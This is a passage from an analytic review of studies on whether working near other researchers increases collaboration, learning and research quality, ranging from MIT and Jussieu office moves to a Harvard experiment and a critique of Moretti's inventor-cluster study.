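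By 1991, the occupants could no longer cut freely into the building's walls because asbestos had been found in them, but they still had the same neighbours. If the freedom to rebuild was what mattered, the building should then have become less productive. This could have been a partial test, but we can't tell from the anecdotes whether it did.

### Ten years of papers and patents

Later research at MIT used the whole campus. Claudel, Massaro and colleagues (2017), in *An exploration of collaborative scientific production at MIT through spatial organization*, matched 40,358 papers and 2,350 patents from 2004 to 2014 to the offices of about 1,000 faculty members. Only 16% of the papers and 19% of the patents involved more than one of them. The team measured the distance between the centres of people's buildings, with an adjustment for floors, and found that collaboration fell with distance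 along an exponential curve:

f(x) = ae^(−bx)

Here f is the frequency of collaboration, x is the distance, a is the frequency at zero distance, and b sets how quickly the frequency falls with distance. MIT News reports that faculty in the same workspace were more than three times as likely to write a paper together as faculty 400 metres apart, and that the frequency halved between 400 and 800 metres. For patents, it fell by more than half over the first 400 metres but didn't halve again until 1,600 metres. An exponential curve falls by the same proportion over equal distances, so these figures fit it only roughly.

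The decline is much more gradual than the Allen curve, which is almost flat beyond 30 metres. One reason may be that Allen counted weekly communication, while this study counted joint work over a decade. The exponential pattern also appeared among pairs from different departments, so it isn't just due to colleagues in the same department sharing a building. Selection may still explain part of it.

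Claudel and colleagues also tested something close to the Building 20 story. They expected more collaboration in central, crowded buildings with a mixture of departments. None of these features was significantly related to how much the occupants published or patented, and crowded, mixed buildings had no more internal collaboration than others. But the few buildings with the most departments had unusually high output, even per person. The team suspected that its measures were incomplete and pointed out that successful work across fields need not produce more papers.

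Patents fit the story better than papers do. The team used an algorithm to find groups of frequent collaborators, then divided the number of departments in each group by its number of members, and did the same for buildings. A group of ten people from four departments would score 0.4. Groups of inventors averaged 0.70 for departments and 0.51 for buildings, so they were more likely to share a building than a department. Groups of coauthors showed the reverse, averaging 0.29 for departments and 0.40 for buildings.

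The paper calls one building, the home of the Koch Institute for cancer research, a clear success. It opened in December 2010 to bring biologists and engineers together, and it soon produced more patents than any other building on campus. About 32% of its papers had authors from more than one MIT faculty office, the highest share at MIT. But the institute also had a $100 million gift, specialised equipment and a mission that called for joint work, so as evidence about proximity it has the same weakness as Building 20.

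### Researchers who moved into the same building

Claudel and colleagues had compared people based on where they already sat. In *Spatial proximity matters*, Salazar Miranda and Claudel (2021) studied office moves instead. MIT renovated offices and opened new buildings between 2005 and 2015, and its administrators decided centrally who moved where. The study followed 961 researchers, who formed about 449,000 pairs.

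In a simple comparison, pairs of researchers in the same building wrote 1.77 more joint papers a year per hundred pairs than pairs in different buildings. When the study compared each pair with itself over time, the difference fell to 0.79. More than half of the apparent advantage reflected other differences between the pairs, such as shared interests. When the study accounted for how much a pair had collaborated the year before, the immediate effect fell to 0.38, with an implied long-run effect of 0.59.

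A second analysis compared the roughly 7,000 pairs who moved into the same building for the first time with pairs who never shared one. The gain was 0.8 papers per hundred pairs in the year of the move, 2.7 three years later and 1.85 after five years. Adjusting for department and past collaboration lowered these figures to 0.37, 2.29 and 1.67. Collaboration had not been rising before the moves, which suggests the gain didn't just continue an earlier trend. Salazar Miranda and Claudel attribute the gap between the two analyses to how each weights moves in different years.

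These effects are large relative to how rarely two MIT researchers publish together, but small for any particular pair. The chance that a pair published together in a given year rose by about 0.2 percentage points. At that rate, a researcher who gained 100 new neighbours would have about one extra coauthor among them every five years, counting a repeat coauthor again each year. The study also counts a paper once for every pair of its authors, so a paper by five MIT researchers counts ten times, and the totals overstate how many papers the university gained.

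The gains were larger for pairs in the same field than for pairs in unrelated fields, by 0.5 to 0.9 papers per hundred pairs depending on the model. They were also larger in buildings with four to seven departments than in buildings with three or fewer. Both can be true because the study sorted all of MIT into eleven broad fields, and several engineering departments probably fall into one of them. The best neighbour may be someone from another department who works on similar problems, rather than someone from a distant field, as a nuclear physicist would be for a linguist. The density of researchers in a building made no detectable difference.

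The moves were not random, so the study does not rule out selection. More than a third of the pairs who came together did so in 2011, just after the Koch Institute's building opened, so the institute's money and equipment may explain some of the gain. The comparison between types of building is even weaker evidence, since buildings with many departments may differ in ways the study didn't measure.

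Salazar Miranda and Claudel also note that they did not measure effects on the rest of the campus. Moving two researchers closer together can take both away from former neighbours, and a researcher who starts a project with someone down the hall has less time for colleagues elsewhere. Collaboration across MIT may therefore have risen less than the study's estimates imply.

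## Does putting researchers near each other cause collaboration?

Catalini's study of the asbestos moves at Jussieu is some of the best evidence on whether proximity causes joint research, because most labs had little say in who their new neighbours would be. At MIT, by contrast, administrators may have put researchers in the same building because they expected them to work together. Two other studies, the Harvard experiment with 90-minute sessions and a study of an American coworking building, come closer to random assignment. Start-ups in the coworking building got offices from a waiting list as rooms came free.

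### The moves at Jussieu

In June 1996 INSERM, the French medical research institute, published a report on how asbestos causes cancer, and the government banned the material from public buildings. Builders had used it throughout the Jussieu campus. A separate public agency took charge of removing it, and from 1997 to 2014 it moved labs in five large waves while it closed and renovated one part of the campus after another. The work was complicated and expensive, so the agency often gave the labs' wishes low priority, and many labs complained. One scientist estimated that the moves had taken up a year of work over a decade, while another, a theorist, had lost about a week.

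Catalini collected 39,527 papers that Jussieu labs published between 1980 and 2010. He used university archives, the agency's website and addresses on the papers to work out which building each lab was in each year. About 6% of the papers were collaborations between different labs on the campus. The moves brought 383 pairs of labs into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one. In a typical year, about 0.4% of all pairs of labs published together.

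### What happened to new neighbours

Moving into the same building made a pair of researchers 1.46 percentage points more likely to publish together in a given year. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.4 to 2.5 points. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be much smaller or larger than 1.46 points.

Catalini reports this as making collaboration 3.5 times more likely. The figure seems to come from dividing the 1.46-point increase by the 0.4% average for all pairs. If so, an average pair would go from 0.4% to about 1.9%, more than four times its old rate, while a pair that already collaborated often would gain much less in proportion. In another of his models, which uses only the 587 pairs that published together at some point, the number of joint papers rises about 2.5 times. The increase in percentage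 points is more useful for planning because the multiple depends heavily on the starting rate.

Collaboration did not start to rise until at least two years after a move, so anyone who evaluated the new layout after a year would have concluded that it had failed. Collaboration had not been rising before the moves either, so there is no sign that labs had arranged to sit next to existing partners.

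At MIT, by contrast, joint papers increased in the same year that researchers moved into the same building. Research and publication usually take longer than that, so some of those papers probably came from projects that began before the move.

The increase at MIT was only about 0.2 percentage points, but that was per pair of individual researchers. Two labs with three researchers each have nine such pairs between them, so at the MIT rate the increase would add up to about 1.8 points. The two studies therefore found effects of roughly the same size.

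### Twenty teams in one building

Suppose a funder moves 20 research teams from different buildings on a campus into one building. These teams form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2). At the average Jussieu rate, fewer than one of those pairs would have published together in a given year. Sharing a building would add about three collaborating pairs a year (190 × 1.46%), with a confidence interval from about one to about five.

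A pair that publishes together three years in a row counts three times, so these would not be three new partnerships every year. If the timing were the same as at Jussieu, the funder would wait at least two years to see any of them.

With 40 teams, there would be 780 pairs, and the same calculation would give about 11 more collaborating pairs. Doubling the number of teams roughly quadruples the predicted gain, but the estimate becomes less reliable as the building gets bigger. It comes from labs that gained a few neighbours at a time, and teams have limited working hours, so they can't keep adding partners in proportion to their neighbours.

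It also applies only to teams that were already on the same campus, within walking distance of each other. Teams from different cities might gain more from sharing a building because they start with less contact, or gain less because they have less in common.

### Fewer partners elsewhere on campus

The study of office moves at MIT did not measure whether new neighbours drew researchers away from colleagues elsewhere on campus. Catalini looked for this at Jussieu, using the author addresses on each lab's papers to identify which other Jussieu labs had co-written them. He compared labs during their relocation with labs that had not yet moved or had already returned.

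During relocation, the share of these addresses that belonged to other labs fell by 2.1 percentage points. The share from labs in the same building rose by about 1.6 points, but the share from labs elsewhere on campus fell by about 3.7. Most of the overall drop came from partnerships between labs that had not worked together before. Labs started more new collaborations within their building but far fewer across the campus.

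Catalini again attributes the smaller share of work with other labs to the new layout, and suggests that labs did more of their work alone. This is plausible, though the moves also disrupted the labs in other ways. The relocated labs published about 11 more papers a year than the comparison labs, so they may not have written fewer papers with other labs, even though the share fell.

Still, the result matters for the example of the 20 teams, because the three extra pairs are a gain only inside the building. If those teams drop projects with people outside it to work together, the field gains fewer than three pairs, and possibly none.

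### When neighbours were separated

At Jussieu, separation had no detectable effect on collaboration. This is consistent with Catalini's conclusion that who works together depends more on the difficulty of finding a partner than on the difficulty of carrying out the joint work.

But the estimate is too noisy to settle the question. In the main model, separation is associated with a 1 percentage point rise in the yearly chance of collaboration (confidence interval −0.7 to +2.8 points). In the model of joint paper counts, it is associated with a fall of about 36% (confidence interval −66% to +18%). A funder who closed a shared office because of this result could still lose half of the joint papers, since a loss that large is within the second interval.

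Many of the separated labs worked in related fields, so they probably still met through teaching and conferences. Their collaboration dipped slightly around the time of the move and then returned to its usual level.

Distance can hinder people who already know each other. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2025) found that a ten-minute walk between buildings reduced the feedback software engineers got from teammates as much as being several states apart. These engineers already shared projects and daily meetings, so they didn't need to search for partners.

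### What neighbours published and read

Catalini does find signs that proximity made joint projects easier to carry out, based on how often other researchers cited the resulting papers. When working together becomes easier, two labs may take on a minor project that would not have been worth many trips across campus, which should produce more papers with few citations. They may also put more effort into a good idea, which should produce more highly cited papers.

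After labs became neighbours, pairs that published together in a given year produced 0.43 more papers in the most-cited quarter of their field, and after labs separated, they produced 0.34 fewer. Both results are statistically significant. The number of papers in the least-cited quarter also rose by 0.21 after labs became neighbours, but this increase could easily be due to chance.

Even the result for the top is less secure than the main finding. It covers only years in which a pair published together, and the 627 pairs averaged fewer than two such years. A pair with only one joint year cannot be used to tell whether work changed after a move, so the estimate depends on a small number of pairs that published together repeatedly.

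Neighbouring labs also came to cite more of the same literature. Five or more years after a move, their references were 20% more similar, with their joint papers excluded by Catalini from the comparison. The similarity began to rise about two years after the move and became statistically detectable well before the rise in collaboration did, so neighbours were probably learning from each other without writing papers together. They also began to publish in journals that only their neighbours had known. Labs that the moves separated came to cite less of the same literature, although they had been more alike than other pairs in the two years before the move.

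These changes would not show up in a count of joint papers, which therefore probably understates how much proximity affected research at Jussieu. The effect was not necessarily good, because a lab that reads what its neighbour reads may discover something useful, or it may stop reading something else.

### Ninety minutes in one room

The Harvard experiment measured a much shorter period of contact but used a real lottery. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues built the lottery into a competition for $800,000 in grants (*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*). Harvard Medical School wanted proposals for new uses of medical imaging, which require people who understand the scanners to work with people who understand the diseases. Applicants had to attend one of three evening symposia in early 2012, and 402 people took part.

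Each evening, the organisers randomly divided the participants among four rooms of 28 to 43 people. In each room, half the people stood beside posters of their research ideas for 45 minutes while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards, all participants received a booklet with everyone's posters and contact details. Scientists in different rooms could therefore still read about each other's ideas, so the experiment tested what meeting in person added.

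Among pairs who attended on the same evening but in different rooms, 0.16% later applied for a grant together. Among pairs who shared a room, 0.28% did, a rate 75% higher. That was 19 pairs, about eight more than expected if the room made no difference.

With so few pairs, the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the basic model, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%, but the rounded figures in their main table imply a wider one, from a slight decrease to an increase of well over 100%.

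If the estimate is roughly right, spending 90 minutes in the same room had about a third of the effect associated with working at the same hospital. That is a large effect for one evening, especially since the participants already worked for the same university system and could look each other up online. It suggests that researchers in the same city overlook people they would be willing to work with, even when they have a strong reason to find partners.

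Most participants did not find a partner at a symposium, though. Two-thirds of the 224 applications included only one person who had attended one. Reviewers, who did not see the applicants' names, gave similar scores whether or not a pair had shared a room. The meetings may have increased the number of joint applications, but there is no sign that they improved the quality.

### Six years later

*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) tracked what participants in the same experiment published between 2013 and 2018. On average, pairs who had shared a room published no more papers together than pairs who had not.

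This does not show that the early effect disappeared. The average pair wrote only 0.03 joint papers in those six years, and the estimate is compatible with anything from a large fall to a rise of about two-thirds. The analysis also covers only 306 participants. Everyone wore an electronic badge that recorded face-to-face conversations, but about a quarter of the badges malfunctioned.

The follow-up did find signs that some participants had learned from each other. Among pairs whose research interests overlapped moderately, those who had talked went on to take up more of each other's topics, as measured by the standard medical keywords on their papers. The increase amounted to about six new keywords per scientist, roughly the number on one paper. Pairs with very similar or very different interests showed no clear gain.

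A one-off meeting is cheap, so it could be worthwhile even if it rarely leads to a paper. But the 75% figure is for applications made within weeks of the event, so it only weakly supports setting up a permanent office.

### Start-ups on a waiting list

*Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) studied contact that lasted months or years, among 251 start-ups in one of the largest technology coworking buildings in the United States. About 35% of the start-ups left each year, and the managers gave the empty rooms to companies on a waiting list. The managers favoured technology companies and local ones, but similar start-ups did not end up closer together than dissimilar ones. The researchers also found no sign that companies stayed on the list to wait for a better room.

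Roche and colleagues recorded whether a start-up adopted web software, such as a tool for tracking website errors, that another start-up on its floor already used. They did not measure joint projects. Adoption happened at least once in 53% of pairs, and the figure was about 2 percentage points higher when the two offices were within 20 metres of each other. Start-ups more than 20 metres apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than start-ups on different floors.

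The increase is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations that randomly chose which pairs counted as close, and only two produced an effect that large. The effect was clear where a neighbour's advice would be most useful, for types of software with many competing products and types new to the start-up, but absent when there were few products to choose from. A company often discovers a tool's faults only after installing it, so a neighbour who has used it can save a lot of trouble.

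Kitchens and other common areas seem to have extended the distance over which start-ups influenced each other. Start-ups 21 to 30 metres apart did so only if the shortest route between them passed through a common area. Neighbours were also somewhat more likely to attend the building's weekly lunch together. These findings support the idea that proximity worked through casual contact, although the researchers couldn't observe the conversations.

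The 20-metre limit is close to the distance at which the Allen curve flattens, and the companies in this study had not chosen their neighbours. This makes it more plausible that distance itself explains part of Allen's pattern. But copying a neighbour's choice of software takes far less commitment than writing a paper with them, so the study is good evidence that useful information spreads over short distances within a building, but only indirect evidence about collaboration.

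### Should neighbours have similar interests?

Catalini tested whether labs that were otherwise unlikely to meet gained most from becoming neighbours. He divided pairs of labs by whether their work was similar before the moves, measuring similarity once by the keywords on their papers and once by the literature they cited.

The estimates are changes in the yearly chance of collaboration, in percentage points, with approximate 95% confidence intervals worked out from the published standard errors:

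| Pairs of labs | After becoming neighbours | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +1.5 (0.4 to 2.5) | +1.0 (−0.7 to 2.8) |
| Similar keywords | +0.6 (−1.9 to 3.0) | −2.0 (−4.2 to 0.2) |
| Different keywords | +1.8 (about 0 to 3.6) | +2.4 (−1.2 to 6.1) |
| Similar references | +0.1 (−5.2 to 5.3) | −0.8 (−4.3 to 2.7) |
| Different references | +1.5 (−0.1 to 3.0) | +0.6 (−2.1 to 3.3) |

Labs doing different work, as judged by their keywords, had an estimated gain of 1.8 points from becoming neighbours, though this was significant only at the 10% level. Labs with similar keywords had no detectable gain. These results do not prove that the two groups differ. The gap between their estimates is 1.2 points, with an interval from about −1.8 to 4.3, and the interval for similar labs easily includes a gain of 1.8 points.

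Labs with similar keywords seem to have collaborated less after they were separated, which would mean that execution costs matter for them. But this result, too, is significant only at the 10% level.

The pattern was the opposite at Harvard, where sharing a room mainly affected pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. Boudreau and colleagues report that these pairs' rate of joint applications rose from 0.35% to 0.94%, although the counts in their tables imply a figure closer to 1.3%. Pairs from different areas showed no measurable increase. One possible reason is that a shared background makes it easier to turn a short conversation into a proposal, particularly with a deadline a few weeks away. Another is that changing clinical area takes years of training, so an interesting stranger from another specialty may not be a practical partner.

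Results for subgroups in small experiments often change with further analysis. *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, an abstract for an earlier version of the Harvard paper, also reported larger effects for previous coauthors and for pairs that included a woman. In the published version, neither difference was statistically significant in the main analysis. Even the result for clinical areas did not hold for published papers. Lane and colleagues estimate that, over the following six years, same-area pairs who had talked at the symposium published one fewer paper together than same-area pairs who had not.

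The other studies also disagree on whether proximity helps similar or dissimilar groups more. At MIT, researchers in the same broad field gained more from sharing a building than researchers in unrelated fields. In the coworking building, closeness raised software adoption by about 4 percentage points among start-ups that differed in their markets, technology and gender balance, compared with about 1.4 points among the rest.

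The studies may disagree partly because they define "different" differently. The Harvard scientists all wanted to use medical imaging, whatever their specialty. Most of the start-ups built digital products, so two companies with different customers could still need the same error-tracking tool. At Jussieu, a pair with below-average similarity could be a chemist and a geologist who used the same method, or two labs with nothing to discuss.

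The best partners may therefore be people who share a problem or a method but know different things about it. Lane and colleagues found some support for this. Pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped, and who talked at the symposium, later published an estimated 1.2 more papers together. But the confidence interval runs from 0.2 fewer to 2.6 more, and only about 80 such pairs had been in the same room. This result justifies another experiment, but it is too uncertain to guide seating decisions.

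## Does proximity make research better?

Labs that became neighbours at Jussieu wrote more papers together, but funders also want to know whether proximity leads to better research. People who say it does may mean that authors who work near each other write better papers, that researchers learn from nearby colleagues, or that researchers with good neighbours get more done. The evidence for learning is fairly good, especially for people early in their careers. The evidence for the other two claims is mixed, and some of the best studies point against them.

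### What citations can measure

Most of these studies use citations to measure quality. Freeman, Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff (2015), in *Why and Wherefore of Increased Scientific Collaboration*, call citations an imperfect measure of a paper's contribution, because authors cite papers for many reasons. Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Being together in place as a catalyst for scientific advance*, asked researchers how much particular papers they had cited had influenced their work, on a scale from 1 (the work would have been very similar without the paper) to 5 (the paper motivated the whole project). The average answer was 2.48, so many cited papers had only a modest influence on the work that cited them.

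Averages can also mislead, because a few papers attract a large share of all citations, so one famous paper can raise the average for a whole building. If nine papers from a building have 10 citations each and a tenth has 100, the average is 19, but it would be 10 without the tenth paper.

Comparing nearby teams with distant ones is even harder, because distant teams are often larger and papers with more authors tend to get more citations. Duede and colleagues also review earlier research which found that researchers are most likely to cite work from their own institution. A team spread over three universities has three sets of colleagues who may cite its paper, instead of one. For both reasons, a distant team could get more citations than a nearby team for a paper of the same quality.

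### Do nearby coauthors write better papers?

The best-known evidence that proximity improves research comes from Harvard. In *Does Collocation Inform the Impact of Collaboration?*, Lee, Brownstein and colleagues (2010) studied about 35,000 life-science papers from 1999 to 2003 with at least one Harvard author. The papers listed only each author's institution, so 15 undergraduates tracked down the offices and labs of 7,300 Harvard authors, partly on foot, according to Harvard Magazine's *"Water cooler" effect may improve scientific research*.

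Papers had fewer citations on average when the first and last authors worked further apart. This was true for distances within a kilometre and for comparisons between authors in the same building, the same city and different cities. Among papers with four or fewer authors, those written within one building had 45% more citations than those whose authors worked in different buildings.

In the life sciences, the first author is usually a student or postdoc and the last author a more senior scientist, often the head of the same lab. The distance between other pairs of authors showed no such relationship with citations. The Harvard result may therefore be mainly about supervision. A student can get help more easily from a supervisor down the hall than from one across town, but this doesn't show whether either of them benefits from working next to another lab.

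Lee and colleagues say that their data can't establish cause. They suggest that senior scientists may keep their most promising projects within their own labs, in which case a project's promise would determine how close together its authors work. The team also found that buildings whose occupants wrote more of their papers in-house had higher average citations, with a correlation of 0.50 across 87 buildings. But researchers at a rich institute may both write highly cited papers and have little need for partners elsewhere.

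Freeman and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teams in the same city. They analysed 125,808 co-authored papers from 1990 to 2010 in particle physics, nanotechnology and biotechnology, each with at least one author in the United States. In almost every year, papers by teams spread over several American cities had more citations than papers by teams in one city.

When the researchers adjusted for publication year and the numbers of authors and references, the difference depended on the field. Teams in several cities had about 1.7 more citations per paper in particle physics and 1.1 more in biotechnology, but 4.0 fewer in nanotechnology. All three differences are statistically significant but small compared with the average of about 26 citations for papers by all-American teams across the three fields.

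It's debatable whether a study like this should adjust for the number of authors. A team willing to work at a distance might recruit two more specialists who make the paper better, and the adjustment would then remove a real benefit of working at a distance. Without the adjustment, though, a distant team's paper may seem better only because it has more authors to publicise it.

Freeman and colleagues also surveyed researchers who had written some of these papers and got 3,452 usable replies, from about a fifth of those they contacted. Most coauthors had first met while working at the same institution, whether their team was local, national or international. On papers written in one place, collaborations most often began between an adviser and a student or postdoc, which makes it more plausible that supervision explains the Harvard result.

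Among two-author teams split between American cities, 64% met in person at least a few times a year. Many distant teams are therefore former colleagues who still visit each other, so their success is weak evidence of how well people would work together if they had never shared a workplace.

These two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the Harvard study measured distances within a city, while the study of three fields treated everyone in the same city as being in the same place. At Jussieu, becoming neighbours seemed to help labs produce highly cited papers, but that estimate depended on few pairs.

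### Citations after the pandemic

Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, used the pandemic to study a sudden loss of in-person contact. They analyzed 1.6 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before journal publication. Preprint dates are a more reliable guide to when the work was done, because journal articles may appear long afterward.

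The average distance between coauthors' institutions had been rising for two decades and rose much faster after 2021. The share of collaborations that crossed institutions had been falling since 2015 but began to rise in 2021. Meanwhile, preprints on subjects other than COVID-19 began to receive fewer citations in their first year, reversing the growth from 2000 to 2020.

The team also estimated how strongly distance discouraged collaboration. In its model, the probability that a new two-author paper connects institutions i and j is proportional to:

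√(sᵢ × sⱼ) / (dᵢⱼ + 100)^α

Here s measures how much each institution collaborates, d is the distance between them in kilometres, and α is how strongly distance reduces collaboration. Suppose a researcher could work with either of two equally active institutions, one 100 kilometres away and the other 900. The researcher is five times as likely to work with the nearer one if α is 1, but only 2.2 times as likely if α is 0.5. The estimated α rose sharply from about 2018 to 2021, then fell until the end of 2023. Distance therefore mattered a great deal in the first year of the pandemic, perhaps because many papers posted that year came from projects that had begun in person.

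Venturini and colleagues suggest that research suffered because people lost spontaneous conversations. But their evidence is only that two trends changed at around the same time, which does not isolate the effect of remote work. The pandemic disrupted research in many other ways, and COVID-19 research may have drawn attention and citations away from other work.

The study also plotted citations against the distance between coauthors. Papers were cited most when that distance fell within a certain range, so greater distance did not always mean fewer citations.

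### Do colleagues influence each other?

Duede and colleagues tried to measure influence more directly than citations can. In 2018 they contacted researchers who had published papers in 2015, in 15 fields from immunology to linguistics. They chose two references from each paper, asked the researcher to rate how much each had influenced the work, and collected 12,309 ratings. Because most researchers were asked about two references, the team could compare ratings by the same person and so account for people who call everything influential.

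Work from the author's own institution scored about 0.65 points higher on the five-point scale than work from another country, and work from a different institution in the same city scored about 0.49 points higher. The difference between these figures could be due to chance, so the study provides little evidence that sharing an institution matters more than sharing a city.

The team also found that work from an author's own institution had a greater advantage when its topic was further from the author's own. Software compared the titles and abstracts of the two papers and gave each pair a similarity score, s, where a higher score means more similar content. In the team's main model, sharing an institution multiplies the odds of a higher influence rating by:

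e^(2.686 − 2.132s)

The paper reports that a shared institution raises these odds 14.7 times, but that figure applies when the similarity score, s, is zero, and researchers rarely cite papers that have nothing in common with their own. The odds are 3.7 times as high at a similarity of 0.65, 2.6 times as high at the average of 0.82, and 1.8 times as high at 0.99. The pattern remains, but the realistic effect is much smaller than the reported one.

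Duede and colleagues conclude that people in the same department influence each other less than people elsewhere in the same university. Their data do not really support this, because about 15% of the pairs of papers shared a department but only 2% shared an institution. Most of the "same department" pairs must therefore have come from departments of the same subject at different universities, such as two chemistry departments. A funder can't use this result to decide whether to mix disciplines within a building.

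Even the main result depends on only about 250 ratings of work from the author's own institution, and the survey covered only papers that authors had chosen to cite. An economist might cite a distant biologist in passing, but cite one at her own university only because a conversation with him changed her project. She may have ignored hundreds of other papers by local biologists, and the survey would leave those out.

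Knowing the author personally was the strongest link between sharing an institution with them and being influenced by their paper. Some respondents were describing work by a supervisor or an existing collaborator, so not all of these relationships were chance acquaintances. The survey also measured how much a paper had influenced the respondent's research, not whether it had made that research better.

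### Do colleagues teach each other?

The evidence on teaching is stronger, though it comes from software engineers. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised 2026) studied engineers at a large American online retailer. Colleagues had to review important code before it went live, so the company had a written record of the advice engineers gave each other.

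Before the pandemic, some teams worked in one building and others were split between two buildings on the same campus. When everyone began working from home in 2020, that difference disappeared. Any advantage that came from sharing a building should have disappeared too.

Before the offices closed, engineers on single-building teams received 1.92 more comments on each program than engineers on teams split between buildings, a difference of 23.9%. After the offices closed, the gap shrank by 1.47 comments, or about three-quarters. The analysis covers 1,055 engineers and 174,014 comments. An algorithm classified the comments by quality, and those that disappeared were disproportionately the helpful, well-reasoned ones.

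The engineers' code also improved when they returned to the office. After the company asked people to come in three days a week, engineers whose whole team was based in one building became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs than engineers on scattered teams. They also became 2.2 points less likely to add files that someone soon deleted, a sign of wasted work. Newer and younger engineers gained about twice as much as average.

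Some of what engineers learned lasted. Those who had spent longer on single-building teams still wrote better code when everybody worked remotely and received similar amounts of feedback. An employer that measured only the current week's work would have missed this benefit.

It would also have missed the effect on senior engineers, who gave most of the feedback and wrote less code when they sat near their teammates. When the offices closed, their output rose relative to that of senior engineers on scattered teams, and the difference returned when the offices reopened. A shared office can therefore make junior people better while making senior people less productive, at least in the short run.

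One remote colleague could reduce the benefit of proximity for a whole team. When a team in one building hired someone who worked elsewhere, the original members gave each other much less feedback, even though they still sat together. Hiring another person in the same building did not have this effect. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that moving meetings online for the new hire weakened the connections among everyone else. If the same is true of research groups, a funder can't assume that a half-full office will produce half the benefit.

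The main weakness is that the study covered young engineers at one company, who were 29 on average and had worked there for 1.4 years before the pandemic. They also had daily meetings and compulsory reviews. A research fellow who works alone on a theoretical problem may have nobody whose job is to check her work, so sitting beside senior researchers might help her more than it helped the engineers, but they might also ignore her.

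### Does losing good colleagues reduce output?

Economists have studied whether good colleagues nearby make researchers more productive by looking at what happens to researchers who suddenly lose them. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) used the Nazi government's dismissal of academics, which began in 1933. He built a record of all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938.

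The Nazi government dismissed academics with Jewish ancestry and those it considered politically unreliable. *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka, 2012), a Japanese summary of Waldinger's study, reports that 13% to 18% of the researchers in Waldinger's data lost their posts in 1933 and 1934. The dismissed researchers were stronger scholars than average and included several Nobel laureates. Some departments lost more than half of their members, while others at the same university lost nobody. These differences had little to do with how well a department's research was going, which makes the dismissals a useful natural experiment.

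Waldinger found no evidence that the scientists who stayed in the worst-hit departments published less than those in departments that lost nobody. Neither the number nor the quality of the colleagues who left had a detectable effect on the people who stayed. If having good colleagues nearby raises output, these losses should have reduced it.

Losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The dismissed scientists and those who stayed almost stopped working together, so scientists whose coauthors emigrated usually lost the collaboration as well as the proximity.

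A version of *Peer Effects in Science* that covers both PhD students and professors reports that the quality of a department's faculty was very important for how students fared but did not affect professors' output. It suggests that students depend on their department because they don't yet have a professional network outside it. The pattern was similar among the software engineers.

Germany after 1933 was a very unusual place to do research. The departments that lost the most people also had the most vacant posts, and the scientists who remained may have gained promotions or equipment that made up for losing colleagues. The study also counts everyone in a department as a peer, so it could miss an effect limited to the people in the next office.

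In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin (2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent scientists who died unexpectedly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by an average of 5% to 8% and did not recover.

The losses depended more on shared ideas than on physical closeness. Collaborators whose topics were closest to the dead scientist's suffered most, according to UC San Diego. Azoulay and colleagues compare such a field to an "invisible college", whose members learn from each other wherever they work. A star in another city who works on a researcher's topic may therefore matter more to that researcher than a star in the same building who works on something else.

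The study covers people who had already written papers with the star, so it doesn't measure how much a neighbour who had never done so would have lost. A death may also end a grant or close a laboratory, so the loss of the star's ideas may not explain all of the decline.

Neither study rules out an indirect benefit of proximity. If two scientists become coauthors because they once shared a corridor, proximity helped create a relationship that is valuable wherever they later work. In these studies, that benefit would appear as an effect of coauthorship. Most coauthors in the survey by Freeman and colleagues had first met at the same institution, which suggests that this could be common.

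### Are inventors more productive in large clusters?

Moretti argues that inventors do benefit from having many others nearby, at the scale of a city. His study follows 109,846 American inventors from 1971 to 2007, all of them in the top tenth by number of patents. He divided them into 895 clusters, each made up of the inventors in one field in one city. After adjusting for lasting differences between inventors and between firms, among other things, he found this relationship:

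patents per inventor ∝ (cluster size)^0.0676

Doubling the size of a cluster would raise each inventor's output by about 5%, since 2^0.0676 is 1.048. A cluster ten times as large would raise it by about 17%. These effects are modest for one inventor, but Moretti estimated that the United States would produce about 11% fewer patents if inventors in each field were spread evenly across its cities.

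An inventor may move to a large cluster just as her career takes off, so Moretti checked whether patenting rose before or after inventors moved. A local subsidy could also attract inventors to a city and help those already there patent more. He therefore used the growth of firms' laboratories in other cities to predict changes in the size of the local cluster.

Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Investors*, shows that both checks were flawed. The test of inventors' moves did not use the changes in cluster size that the moves produced. The other check had a coding error. Because the data were not in order by city, the code sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's instead of measuring change within a city. When Wiebe corrected the two problems, neither analysis found a statistically significant effect. The journal that published the original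 article has accepted his comment, according to *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026).

Larger clusters are still correlated with more patenting, but the evidence that they cause it is now much weaker. There could still be an effect. Wiebe notes that the data may misclassify some moves, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

Moretti also reported that patents from larger clusters attracted more citations, which suggested higher quality. His analysis used the logarithm of citations, which is undefined for zero, so the code added 0.00001 to every count. As a result, the first citation counted two and a half times as much as the next 99 (a change of 11.5 versus 4.6 on the log scale). In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe reports that more standard methods reverse the result, with inventors in larger clusters receiving fewer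 citations. He suggests that large clusters may produce more patents that companies want mainly for use in lawsuits.

One of Wiebe's corrections strengthened the case for clusters. He found that the link between size and patenting is much stronger in large clusters than in small ones. If that link were causal, spreading inventors evenly would reduce patenting by about three times as much as originally estimated. But after he adjusted for patent quality, the estimated loss was again close to the original figure.

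Coefficient Giving, the funder of the shared office in Berkeley, had hired Wiebe to extend the study. Wiebe says the study was the funder's main evidence on technology clusters for its housing policy grants.

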